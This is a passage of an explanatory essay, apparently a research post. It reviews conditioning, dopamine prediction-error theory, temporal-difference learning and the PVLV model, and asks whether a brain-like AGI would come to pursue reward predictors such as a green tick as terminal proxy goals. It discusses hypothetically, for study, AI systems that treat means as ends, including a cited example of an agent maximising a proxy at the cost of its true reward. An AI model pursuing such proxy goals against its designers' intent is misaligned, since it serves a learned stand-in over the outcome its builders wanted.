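# Sign-tracking, conditioned reinforcement and the formation of proxy goals in brain-like AGI

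## Conditioning, dopamine and learned value

In a common laboratory test of conditioning, a lever slides into a rat's chamber for eight seconds and then retracts, and a food pellet drops into a cup beside it. The pellet comes whatever the rat does. After a few days, some rats run to the lever as soon as it appears and press it until it retracts, while others go to the food cup and wait there. Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, pooled the records of 1,878 rats, each trained with about 125 of these pairings. They classed 35% as sign-trackers, which approach the lever, and 30% as goal-trackers, which approach the cup. The rest did some of both. Rats that received levers and pellets at unrelated times developed neither habit, so both are learned.

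Conditioning is learning in which an animal changes its behaviour because one event has regularly come before another. The pellet is a primary reward, or unconditioned stimulus (US), which is rewarding without any learning. The lever is a cue, or conditioned stimulus (CS), which meant nothing to the rat at first but came to predict the pellet. A drive is an innate need, such as hunger, whose current strength determines how rewarding the matching primary reward is. Meyer and colleagues interpret earlier evidence as showing that a cue's pull is something like the value it has acquired multiplied by the animal's current drive. Their own rats had free access to food outside the chamber, so the lever could attract an animal that was not starving.

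The lever experiment is a case of Pavlovian learning because the pellet arrives regardless of what the animal does. The term comes from Ivan Pavlov, whose hungry dogs salivated at a signal for food. In instrumental learning, the reward depends on the animal's behaviour. The classic example is Edward Thorndike's cats, which solved puzzles by trial and error and repeated whatever had worked. Real behaviour often mixes the two. *PVLV* (O’Reilly, Frank and colleagues, 2007), which sets out a brain-based model of how cues acquire value, notes that most researchers think the same brain signal trains both.

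### Learning from errors

Leon Kamin's experiments on rats disproved the early theory that an animal will link a cue to a reward whenever the two occur close together in time. Kamin first trained rats on one cue until they had nothing more to learn about it, then added a second cue alongside it and kept delivering the same outcome. The rats learned little or nothing about the second cue, although it came just before the outcome every time. This effect is known as blocking. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, treat it as the finding that established that the difference between what an animal predicts and what it gets drives learning.

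Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned that idea into a formula in 1972. In its simplest form the Rescorla-Wagner rule is

V ← V + α(R − V)

Here V is the reward the animal predicts from the cue, R is the reward it receives, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error. Suppose α is 0.2, a pellet is worth 1, and the rat starts by expecting nothing.

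| Trial | Prediction before (V) | Error (R − V) | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.410 | 0.672 |

Each trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so learning is fast at first and then slows. If no pellet came on trial 6, R would be 0, the error would be −0.672, and the prediction would fall to about 0.54.

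Blocking follows if we also assume that the animal's prediction is the sum of the values of all the cues present. Suppose the reward is 1 and a tone already predicts all of it, so the tone has a value of 1. If a light is then added, the total prediction is still 1, so the error is zero and the light gains no value.

### How value moves from the food to the cue

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as a single unit, with no representation of time within it, so it breaks down if applied moment by moment. When the lever slides out, there is no food yet, so R is 0 and the rule trains any expectation at that moment towards zero. O'Reilly and colleagues regard this as a serious gap, because a signal at the moment of the cue is useful to the animal. For example, someone who notices cookies in a jar gets a reward signal immediately, and that signal can reinforce walking over and opening the jar,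 well before they eat a cookie.

In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, closed the gap with temporal-difference (TD) learning. They changed what the learner predicts. V now stands for all the reward still to come from the present moment on, with later rewards counting for less. The error becomes

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is any reward received in this step, V(now) is the value of the moment the animal is leaving, V(next) is the value of the moment it is entering, and γ (between 0 and 1) is the discount on the future. The learner then adjusts V(now) by α times δ. The important change is that δ can be positive when no reward has arrived, provided that prospects have improved.

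We can see the effect by splitting the lever's eight seconds into an early half and a late half, with γ = 0.9 for each step, α = 0.2 as before, and all values starting at zero. On trial 1, the only error comes when the pellet drops at the end of the late half. That error is 1, and it raises the late half's value to 0.2. On trial 2, the rat moves from the early half, worth 0, into the late half, worth 0.2. This produces an error of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 even though the rat has not eaten yet, and the early half's value rises to 0.036. On trial 3, the lever's appearance itself produces a small positive error, because it takes the rat from an empty chamber into a moment that now has some value.

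After many trials the late half is worth 1 and the early half 0.9. The pellet no longer causes an error, because the rat fully expects it, so it no longer drives learning. The lever's arrival now does, with an error of about 0.8. The error doesn't move back any earlier because the rat can't predict when the lever will arrive. Meyer and colleagues varied the interval between trials at random from 30 to 150 seconds, and nothing in the empty chamber signaled when the next lever was due.

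In this simple version, value moves back one step per trial. Many versions also keep a fading trace of recent moments, so that one error can adjust the values of several moments at once and value moves back faster. Programs trained by TD learning have played backgammon at master level, and the method still underlies a good deal of machine learning.

### Dopamine as the error signal

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons release across wide areas of the forebrain. *Thorndike's Law 2.0*, a paper on dopamine and energy use, puts the irregular background (or tonic) firing of these neurons at about four to five spikes a second. Phasic dopamine refers to short, fast bursts on top of that background and brief pauses in it.

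In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the phasic activity of dopamine neurons in macaque monkeys closely resembled δ. The neurons fired a burst when a reward came unexpectedly (r is 1, the prediction is 0, the error is positive) and also at a cue that predicted reward, where r is 0 but the value has jumped. Their firing did not change when a fully predicted reward arrived, and it dipped when a predicted reward failed to arrive. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons recorded in those experiments showed this pattern. The match can also be numerically close. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a later review, describes a task in which the responses of monkey dopamine neurons followed the rise and fall of the TD error from step to step.

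This is the dopamine prediction-error hypothesis, that phasic dopamine is the brain's δ and causes other regions to learn what to expect. A resemblance between dopamine firing and the formula does not show that the firing causes learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether it does in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, using a version of Kamin's blocking experiment. They trained rats to expect sugar water during a sound, then added a light, which rats normally fail to learn about. In one group, they used a laser to activate dopamine neurons just as the expected sugar water arrived, imitating a prediction error that would not normally occur. When the light later appeared alone, these rats looked for sugar water much more than rats stimulated between trials or rats whose neurons did not respond to the laser. The difference was clear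 on the first test trial but only marginal over all three. In a separate test, stimulation did not make rats prefer the sugar water it accompanied, so it seems to have made the rats learn about the light without making the sugar water more attractive.

In a more recent search for the subtraction in the equation, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint on mice, stimulated one class of neuron in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region that receives much of the dopamine. The stimulated cells followed the pattern of stimulation, while the dopamine neurons that project to the same region followed its change over time. These dopamine neurons fired in a burst when stimulation began, dipped when it ended, and fired slightly less than normal while it held steady, which is what the equation gives when γ is below 1. The mice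 had learned no task, so the circuit appears to compute the difference without training. The discount factor, γ, is much less certain. The recordings implied a value of about 0.53 per second, close to one earlier estimate from mice and far from another of about 0.9. A pellet eight seconds away would keep 43% of its value at 0.9 but less than 1% at 0.53.

Few researchers now think that the hypothesis is complete. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call its original form "probably too simple". O'Reilly and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that there was no strong evidence of a burst moving backwards step by step, as some versions of TD learning require. Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020), in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, note that when more than a few seconds separate cue and reward, dopamine neurons start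 to burst at the cue but keep most of their burst at the reward, even after long training, whereas in the worked example above the error at the reward had to vanish. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, found that dopamine release shifted from the pellet to the lever in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers, although both had learned what the lever predicted.

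In a rival theory, the brain works backwards, searching the events before a reward for what might have caused it. The timing of learning in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (February 2026) favours this view. Dopamine responses to a cue emerged after about 25 trials in which the reward was left out, but the dip at the missing reward took about 107. Under standard TD learning, the two should develop together. The paper acknowledges that a modified TD model, in which the animal learns the timing of a reward later than its link to the cue, might also fit. Others have argued from different experiments that the brain does predict forwards, but *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) disputes their interpretation, so the question is open. The dispute has limited bearing on the lever, because in both theories a cue comes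 to trigger dopamine through its link with a reward.

### What is scored and what is expected

The equations contain two quantities that are easy to confuse. R (or r) comes from a reward function, which determines what counts as good and how good it is. In an animal, this function is largely innate; O'Reilly and colleagues describe its output as the value "hardwired" into a primary reward. V comes from a value function, which estimates future reward from the learner's experience. In the table above, the pellet was worth 1 from the first trial, while the lever's value had risen only to 0.672 after the fifth.

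V and R also seem to be physically separate in the brain. In another of Campbell and colleagues' experiments, an odour came before an artificial release of dopamine that stood in for a reward. Cells in the nucleus accumbens behaved like V rather than R, responding more and more to the odour as training went on but not responding directly to the dopamine release.

A value function estimates future reward, and the estimate can be wrong. If the experimenter unplugs the feeder overnight, the lever's value is too high the next morning and stays too high until enough prediction errors have reduced it. A reward function may be a poor choice from its designer's point of view, but nothing in the learning process corrects it, because that process measures error against it. Values also carry little information. In both equations V is a single number that represents how good the lever is, with no record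 of the banana-flavoured pellets these rats ate. A stored estimate of this sort is called a cached value. Since rewards mostly lie in the future, an agent that has to act now must rely on its values. The reward function therefore shapes behaviour indirectly, through its past effects on the value function.

Animals can learn without reward. Dudhabhate and Costa describe work by Edward Tolman and others in which animals learned associations while exploring freely and used them only later. An animal therefore has a model of its world as well as values, and it can use the model to work out what leads to what.

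### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. A brain-like AGI would do this with algorithms similar to the brain's. Its designers would write a set of fixed drives to serve as its reward function. The system would learn a model of the world from experience and use it to generate thoughts and plans. Evaluators trained by the drives would score these thoughts and plans as they arose, and the system would act on the ones that scored well.

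Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that developers first train to predict text, then adjust by reinforcement learning, using scores from human raters or automatic checks. These systems have nothing like hunger, which rises and falls and changes how much a reward is worth, and the scoring usually stops when training ends. Findings about rats and dopamine apply to them only loosely.

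For a brain-like design the link is closer, because its builders would write the reward function but not the value function. If they included a drive that human praise satisfies, and a green tick usually appeared on a screen a few seconds before the praise, the tick would play the same role as the lever and would acquire value under either of the rules above. Would a brain-like AGI come to want such predictors for their own sake, as some rats seem to want the lever, and would it still want them once they no longer led to anything its drives reward?

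## What would make a learned goal terminal

To decide whether an agent wants a cue for its own sake, we need a definition of an end. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) defines ends for agents that plan by searching a tree of possible actions and outcomes. The agent's transition function holds its beliefs about what leads to what, for instance that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. Its reward function assigns a number to each outcome, perhaps 10 to the chocolate and 0 to the fridge. An end is an outcome whose number is not zero, while a means has a number of zero and matters only because it leads to an end.

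An outcome can be both an end and a means, as running is for someone who enjoys it and also does it to stay healthy. Rigoli avoids the word "goal" because people use it for either. For example, a volunteer in a laboratory may have the goal of reading out words while ignoring their colours, but only want to please the experimenter and attach no value to the reading itself. A terminal goal is an end in Rigoli's sense. Its value doesn't depend on what it leads to, so the agent keeps pursuing it even when it leads to nothing.

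A proxy goal is something an agent pursues because it accompanied reward in training, but which can occur without that reward. This definition covers only the goal's origin, so it doesn't specify whether the agent pursues the proxy as a means or an end. For example, a green tick might appear on a screen shortly before a brain-like AGI receives praise. If the AGI's planning assigns no value to the tick itself, the AGI will stop pursuing it once it learns that praise no longer follows, but if the planning assigns the tick positive value of its own, the AGI will keep pursuing it.

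Even a small number in the wrong place can matter a great deal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study an AI that learns a proxy reward function r̂ from a person's choices. They represent the person's terminal goals by a reward function r and the instrumental ones by the value function V, the reward still to come. The AI conflates the two if, apart from scale and an added constant,

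r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

with β above 0 and at most 1. The larger β is, the more the AI treats means as ends.

Their example is a loop of three states: a common state with a reward of 0, which the agent rarely leaves; an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay as long as it likes; and a terminal state with a large reward M, which leads back to the common state. Suppose M is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state. A full loop takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy assigns the instrumental state +1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, the loop earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

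Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their example, but they expect similar trouble wherever a rewarding state is hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding one is easy. Their mix-up arises between a person and an AI, but it has a counterpart inside a single agent, where r would be the drives and r̂ the numbers the agent plans with. An AGI that could put ticks on its own screen but had to wait for people to praise it would be in a similar position.

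### Four claims about a valued cue

The statement that an AGI "values the tick" could mean at least four things. It might only mean that the tick has value because it has come before praise. That would be true even of an agent that worked out the tick's value afresh each time, by recalling that praise follows and checking how much it currently wants praise. A stronger claim is that the value is cached, so the agent needn't think of praise at all. A cached value might trigger dopamine, or turn the agent's camera towards the screen, while the planner still scored ticks at zero. The third possible meaning is that the tick is an end, so the planner itself prefers futures with more ticks in them. Lastly, the agent might endorse this end on reflection, meaning it would choose to keep wanting ticks after considering how it came to want them.

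Money is the traditional hard case because nobody is born wanting it. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and is worth only what it buys. Yet many people come to want it for itself. Mill observed that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and keeps growing while the desires that money could satisfy weaken. He concluded that for such people, money has changed from a means to happiness into a part of it.

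Mill also believed that people desire a thing only so far as they find the idea of it pleasant. He therefore added that mere possession makes the miser happy, or that the miser expects it to. One could reply that the miser's end is the pleasure of possession and the coins are still a means to it. G. E. Moore objected to the passage on different grounds in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore argued that coins cannot be part of a feeling, and that by calling them part of happiness Mill had erased the distinction between means and ends on which his own theory depended. Moore blamed this on a confusion between what people desire and what is desirable.

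Moore's distinction is useful here whether or not Mill's hedonism is right. A miser can treat money as an end in his planning even if it isn't worth wanting and he doesn't, on reflection, think it is. Mill himself described people who act from habit against their deliberate preference.

### Functional autonomy and hidden rewards

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) extended the miser's case to adult motives. He thought that these motives grow out of earlier ones, and ultimately out of the bodily needs of infancy, but then sustain themselves. Their remaining bond to the earlier motives is "historical, not functional". His examples include a wealthy banker who once went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea, and a businessman who has been financially secure for years but works himself into illness, and sometimes back into poverty, to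 carry on his plans. Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it after eating their fill, and rats that had learned a long, difficult path kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one.

William McDougall, who traced all motives to instincts, had already objected that if a habit can become a motive, constant practice should make it ever more compelling. Yet people don't walk or get dressed for the sake of doing so, despite years of practice. Allport accepted much of this and amended his theory so that only unfinished skills and interests motivate people, while a perfected skill becomes a mere instrument again. The amended theory still explains the miser, since a hoard is never complete. It explains the rats less well, because a well-learned path looks more like a perfected skill than an unfinished project.

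A more serious objection is that some unnoticed reward may still maintain the motive. B. F. Skinner gives an example in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; put online by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). A man walking down the street says that he is going to mail a letter, and he does mail it. But he may be walking mainly because he has met someone important to him on such walks before, and he may not know this. The miser's hoard might likewise still bring him attention from relatives hoping to inherit, or relief from a fear of poverty.

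The hidden reward also does not have to come often. Skinner describes giving pigeons a little food every fifteen seconds regardless of what they were doing. Whatever a bird happened to be doing when food arrived became more likely, and the birds developed rituals such as hopping from one foot to the other. Once established, a ritual continued even when food came infrequently.

Allport's everyday cases can't answer this objection, because nobody had taken away the possible hidden rewards to see what happened. But the objection can't be proved wrong if its defenders can suggest a new hidden reward after each failed search, so they have to name the suspected reward before the experiment. Money makes this very difficult, because a meal would satisfy hunger but not the other needs that money has served. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Skinner called money the "archetypal generalized reinforcer",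 meaning a cue that has been paired with many different primary rewards, and added that it reinforces people even when they don't exchange it for anything.

The miser is therefore poor evidence, though a vivid example. A rat with one lever and one kind of food is better evidence. A brain-like AGI could be better still, because its builders would have written its reward function and could log every reward it produced to check whether any drive was still rewarding ticks.

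### How a cue could enter the reward function

Rigoli calls outcomes that evolution made rewarding or punishing innate incentives, and asks whether learning can add acquired ones. His evidence that it can comes from experiments in which rats kept working for a cue for food after researchers had made the food unwanted. He thinks the standard experiment, in which rats press a lever that produces only a light that has repeatedly come before food, is not enough, because the rats may press in the hope of food, in which case the light is still a means. From the experiments with unwanted food, he infers that conditioning first gives the cue a cached value, and that this value then enters the animal's reward function when it is deciding what to do, which makes the cue an end.

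Planners also use subgoals, which differ from acquired ends because they matter only as a means to something else. Someone who sets out to become a businessman only to get rich has no reason to continue once a better way to get rich appears. Subgoals and acquired ends both save effort. A chess player can't search every line of play to the end of the game, and a hungry animal can't think through every route to food. Rigoli suggests that conditioned reinforcement evolved as a shortcut for such problems. If a cue leads to good things in most situations, an animal can seek the cue and ignore the details of the situation.

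He also proposes that people acquire ends by copying other people's. In one experiment, children aged three to five did no better at a task when correct answers earned a plastic disc. After they watched other children receive discs, earning discs did improve their performance. Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end, since it had never led these children to anything else of value. The hidden-reward objection applies here too, because young children may find it rewarding to have what others have.

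Rigoli rejects as too strict the likely objection from people trained in reinforcement learning that a cached value is an estimate of reward (V) and so by definition cannot be part of the reward function (R). If an agent can learn its reward function at all, something learned must be able to enter it. A cached value is a natural candidate because it records how good a thing is without reference to what the thing leads to. Experiments would have to determine whether cached values do enter the reward function.

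This reply succeeds because the term "reward function" covers two jobs. One is to score outcomes while the agent plans, and the other is to supply the R in the prediction error that trains the agent's values. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), de Font-Reaulx says that whatever plays the role of reward in us must, among other things, provide update signals, which is the second job. Rigoli's definition of an end concerns the first job, which a stored estimate can do. Chess programs, for example, use stored estimates to score the positions where their search stops. People may do something similar. According to *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), learners compress complicated information about a goal into a stable reward function, and their valuation of the goal becomes more automatic. The scores would then be learned, but the learners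 might still pursue the goal only as a means to someone's approval.

Suppose the cached value of a cue, such as a light, also served as the reward that trains it. If that value were 0.8, R − V in the Rescorla-Wagner rule would be 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the light would keep its value however long the food was absent. Yet Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers gradually stop motivating animals when the innate reward no longer comes. Innate drives can therefore probably still train away a learned goal.

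Rigoli's inference from lever-pressing to planning is weaker. When a rat presses and the light comes on, the TD error is γV(light) − V(now). If the light has enough cached value, this error is positive and strengthens the press. This requires neither a decision tree nor a reward function that includes the light, so a rat that never plans could learn to press for the light and keep pressing after the food had lost its appeal. The experiments Rigoli relies on are better evidence that value is cached than that the rat treats the cue as an end in itself.

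### Five tests

Devaluation makes the primary reward unwanted, by satiety or by pairing it with illness. The experimenter then measures what the agent will do for the cue, withholding the reward so that the agent can't learn its new value during the test. If interest in the cue collapses, the agent was working out the cue's value from the reward. If interest persists, the agent has stored some value, but that value may belong to an action and not to the cue. Rigoli notes that ordinary reward-seeking resists devaluation after long but not short training, so a habit can pass this test.

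The experimenter can also change the drive and leave the reward alone. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and later let one group eat its fill. While the lever produced no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When it produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had only eaten this food when hungry and had to taste it on a full stomach to learn that it was now worth little. Allport's well-fed rats may not have learned this either. Persistence after a change of drive is therefore informative only if the agent has already experienced the reward under the new drive.

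In extinction, the cue keeps appearing without the reward it used to predict, which measures how long the cue's value lasts without that support. Persistence over the first few trials shows little, because the agent may still expect the reward. An eventual decline is also ambiguous, because a goal is terminal if nothing else supports it now, and an agent can later lose such a goal. The behaviour may also return in a new setting, so its decline does not prove that the cue has lost its value.

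Omission controls for the kind of accidental reinforcement that produced the pigeons' rituals. If a rat presses the lever and a pellet then drops, the pellet may be reinforcing the press, even though it would have come anyway. The experimenter cancels the pellet whenever the rat touches the lever, so a rat that goes on touching it can't be doing so because food follows. But the lever still predicts food on trials when the rat doesn't touch it, so it keeps some value. A simple reflex to approach valued cues would produce the same behaviour, so omission can't show that the rat plans to reach the lever.

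One test is whether the agent will give up something else it wants, such as food, rest or safety, to get the cue. The amount it gives up measures how much it values the cue, but doesn't show that the cue is a terminal goal, because people also make sacrifices for means, as when they buy a train ticket. Habit is another possible explanation. The rats that kept to the long path travelled farther than they had to, but may have done so out of habit.

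The tests are much more informative in combination. Suppose an agent has experienced the reward as worthless and has learned that the cue no longer leads to it. If the agent then works out a new way to get the cue, and gives up something valuable to do so, neither habit nor a mistaken expectation of reward explains the behavior well. This still wouldn't show that the agent endorses its goal. Showing that would require an agent that can examine its own wants and report or revise them, which a rat can't do.

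### The argument

The case that a brain-like AGI would acquire terminal goals from its cues rests on five premises.

| Premise | Section that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. A PVLV-like system gives value to whatever reliably precedes drive satisfaction. | How PVLV gives value to a cue |
| 2. That value moves behaviour by itself. | Sign-trackers and goal-trackers; Cues that reinforce behaviour on their own |
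| 3. The value survives when the reward stops mattering or stops coming. | When the reward loses its value; When the reward stops coming |
| 4. The value attaches to what the agent plans for, and not only to reflexes. | From valued cues to goals an agent plans for |
| 5. An engineered system would share these features. | Proxy goals in artificial agents |

If all five premises hold, a brain-like AGI would pursue some predictors of drive satisfaction as ends in themselves. The premises don't require the AGI to endorse these ends on reflection, because an agent can pursue an end it would rather not have.

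The first premise is too broad, because blocking shows that a reliable cue gains little value unless it adds to what the agent already predicts.

The first two premises could be true of an agent with no learned terminal goals. It would pursue ticks while they led to praise, and stop when the praise stopped or it no longer wanted praise. The third premise excludes such an agent, but it covers two situations, and a goal may survive one but not the other. A cue could keep its value after the animal stops wanting the food, yet lose it over repeated trials without food. Even a temporary terminal goal could matter in an AGI if the system did something irreversible while it had that goal.

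The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Rigoli's evidence doesn't settle. An AGI that merely glanced at ticks would be far less worrying than one that made plans to obtain them. For the fifth premise, there is a general reason to expect some similarity, since any planner with limited computing power needs stored values to stand in for the futures it can't search. Engineers could still decide how those values affect the system's choices and how often it recalculates them from its drives.

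## How PVLV gives value to a cue

PVLV, pronounced "Pavlov", divides the work of TD learning between two systems. The learned value system, in the amygdala, gives value to cues and triggers a dopamine burst when a valued cue appears. The primary value system, in the ventral striatum (a forebrain region that includes the nucleus accumbens), learns when a reward is due and cancels the burst that the reward would otherwise cause.

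O'Reilly and colleagues made this split because TD learning passes value back one moment at a time, so it works best when the same events always lead from the cue to the reward. Their example is a dog that hears its leash jingle before a walk. The owner may first go to the bathroom, turn off the television and check e-mail, but dogs still learn what the jingle means. A TD learner can bridge such a gap with a fading trace of recent moments, but this makes its timing less precise. PVLV links the jingle to the walk directly, as long as the dog still has the jingle in working memory when the walk begins. If a brain-like AGI learned this way, a green tick could gain value even if the events between the tick and the praise varied every time.

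### From the cue to the dopamine burst

The 2020 version of the model, by Mollick and colleagues, is the most useful for testing the first premise because it specifies each step. When a lever appears shortly before food, the sight of it first activates neurons in the basolateral amygdala, which receives dense input from the senses and the cortex. Some neurons there respond to one kind of primary reward, such as food. Learning strengthens the connections from the lever to the food neurons until the lever alone can activate them. Other neurons in the region become active when expected food doesn't come, and inhibit the food neurons.

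The signal then passes to the central amygdala, where one group of neurons represents the evidence that food is coming and another represents the evidence that it isn't. An output region computes the difference for each kind of reward, and the sum of these differences goes to the PPTg (pedunculopontine tegmental nucleus), a small structure in the brainstem. In the model, the PPTg compares this sum with its value one step earlier. If the sum has risen, the PPTg excites the dopamine neurons by the amount of the rise, and they fire a burst. If it has fallen or stayed the same, the PPTg sends nothing, a one-sidedness that modellers call rectification.

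Experiments support parts of this pathway. Stimulating the output region of the central amygdala makes dopamine neurons burst. Steady activity in the basolateral amygdala does not seem to cause further bursts, so something between the amygdala and the dopamine neurons probably detects change. It is less certain that the PPTg does this. Some PPTg cells respond to rewards and others to the cues that predict them, but the subtraction is still a hypothesis.

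### Cancelling the expected reward

The lever also sets up an expectation of food in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. This expectation is specific to food and changes with the time since the lever appeared, so it can indicate when the food is due. Mollick and colleagues supply this signal by hand rather than simulating the orbitofrontal cortex. They give the model a separate input for each time step after each cue, so it does not have to learn to track the time since the cue.

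The timing signal drives neurons in the ventral striatum that Mollick and colleagues call patch neurons, which learn to fire when the food normally arrives. They inhibit the dopamine neurons directly, which blocks the burst that food would otherwise cause. They also excite the lateral habenula, a structure whose activity makes dopamine neurons pause. Food inhibits the habenula, which roughly balances the excitation from the patch neurons. If no food arrives, the habenula becomes active and the dopamine neurons pause.

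Recordings from the habenula suggest that both routes are needed. Habenula activity rose when a predicted reward was missing but stayed flat when the reward arrived, so something else must have blocked the dopamine burst at the predicted reward. Timing is another reason to have two routes, because the brain can start to block a burst a little before the reward is due but can't detect that it is missing until that time has passed.

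The expectation ends when the food arrives, so if the food comes early, dopamine neurons fire a burst but don't pause at the usual time. The simplest form of TD learning predicts a pause, because its prediction of food persists after the animal has eaten. In PVLV, the expectation in the orbitofrontal cortex represents the food, not the lever. This bears on whether an agent could adopt the lever as a goal.

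### The learning rules

The rule for the connections from the cue to the amygdala is

Δw = ε × x(before) × (1 + |δ|) × (y* − y(before))

Here Δw is the change in the strength of the connection from the lever to a food neuron, and ε is the learning rate. x(before) is the activity of the lever's input one step (100 milliseconds) earlier. δ is phasic dopamine, positive for a burst and negative for a pause, and |δ| is its size. y(before) is the food neuron's activity one step earlier, and y* is its activity now. The connection therefore strengthens if the lever was present a moment ago and the food neuron has just become more active.

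Dopamine also affects y*:

y* = g(n + γ × f(δ) × y)

where n is the neuron's excitatory input, y is its activity, and g converts the total into a new level of activity. γ sets how strongly dopamine affects that type of neuron. f(δ) rises with dopamine in neurons that mainly carry D1 dopamine receptors, such as the food neurons. It falls with dopamine in neurons that mainly carry D2 receptors, such as those that represent missing food. A burst therefore favours learning that food is coming, and a pause favours learning that it isn't. Multiplying by y means that dopamine has no effect on a silent neuron.

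The factor (1 + |δ|) equals 1 when there is no phasic dopamine, so the amygdala would keep learning without any. Yet Mollick and colleagues also write that learning has to depend on some phasic dopamine, because otherwise the drop in amygdala activity when the food ends would undo what the amygdala learned when the food began. Their appendix refers back to the same equations and doesn't resolve the conflict.

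Whether the software learns without phasic dopamine depends on the version and its settings. According to documentation on pkg.go.dev, a site for programs in the Go language, zero dopamine stops all learning unless a baseline parameter is above zero. A later rewrite, also documented there, uses one plus the size of the dopamine signal, so it learns without phasic dopamine.

The reported results of the 2020 model fit a small baseline best. In its blocking simulation, a redundant cue gains a little value even though the reward no longer triggers dopamine, which couldn't happen if learning stopped at zero dopamine. A baseline as large as 1 would cause the problem that Mollick and colleagues describe, at least in a simplified version of the model. Once the food was fully predicted, the lever would lose more value than it gained on each trial. We can safely say that phasic dopamine speeds up learning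 in the amygdala, but not that the amygdala needs it to learn.

The rule for the patch neurons is simpler:

Δw = ε × f(δ) × x × max(y, b)

Here x is the timing signal, y is the patch neuron's activity, and b is a supporting signal from amygdala neurons for the same reward. At first the patch neuron is silent, so y is 0 and the neuron needs b to learn. Later its own activity supports learning instead. A dopamine burst strengthens the expectation of food and a pause weakens it. When food no longer causes a burst, δ is 0 and learning stops, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

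### One lever, one pellet

A typical trial in the model has five steps. Nothing happens in step 0. The lever appears in step 1 and stays on in step 2, the food arrives in step 3, and both are gone by step 4.

An example with numbers shows how the two systems interact. Suppose food raises the food neuron's activity to 1, and the lever alone raises it to the strength of the connection between the lever and the neuron, which starts at 0. Let the learning rate be 0.5 in the amygdala and 0.2 in the striatum, and let b be 0.5. We set the baseline discussed above to zero, so the amygdala's learning is proportional to |δ|. We also ignore dopamine's extra effect on y* to keep the arithmetic short.

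On trial 1 the lever has no effect in steps 1 and 2. In step 3 the food raises the food neuron's activity from 0 to 1 and causes a burst of 1. The lever was present one step earlier, so its connection grows by 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. The patch neurons' expectation grows by 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. In step 4 the food neuron's activity returns to 0, but the PPTg does not respond to the fall, so there is no dopamine and no further learning.

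On trial 2 the lever raises the food neuron's activity to 0.5 as soon as it appears, which causes a burst of 0.5. The food then causes a burst of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The food neuron's activity rises by only 0.5, so the connection grows by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

| Trial | Burst at the lever | Burst at the food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
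| 20 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

If the experimenter withheld the food on trial 20, the lever would still cause a burst of 0.99 in step 1, and the pause of about −0.93 would come only in step 3. Any effect of the burst on behaviour would therefore come before the system could detect that the food was missing.

### Why the cue learns first

The burst at the lever is almost complete by trial 5, while the burst at the food has lost only about a third of its size. For a while the animal therefore gets a large dopamine signal from both, and the two bursts add up to nearly 1.6 on trial 4, compared with 1 at the start. In simple TD models the total stays fixed, because the signal moves from the food to the lever. Animals look more like PVLV in this respect. *Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning* (Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, 2010), which describes an intermediate version of the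 model, cites recordings in which near-maximal bursts at both the cue and the reward continued for hundreds of trials. Mollick and colleagues concede that some versions of TD learning can also produce this overlap, so it can't be used to choose between the theories.

In PVLV, the amygdala must learn faster than the striatum. The food's burst drives much of the learning about the lever, so if the striatum cancelled the burst too soon, the lever would be undervalued. If the amygdala's learning rate in the example were instead 0.1, and the striatal expectation closed half of the remaining gap on every trial, the food's burst would almost disappear within six trials and the lever's value would stop at about 0.19.

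This gives the builders of a brain-like AGI some control over its proxies. They could limit the value of a green tick by making the system learn quickly to expect praise. But the tick's value would then be too low for the amount of praise that followed, and the system would lose much of the benefit of learning values. A baseline that allowed learning without dopamine would weaken this control.

### Which cues gain value

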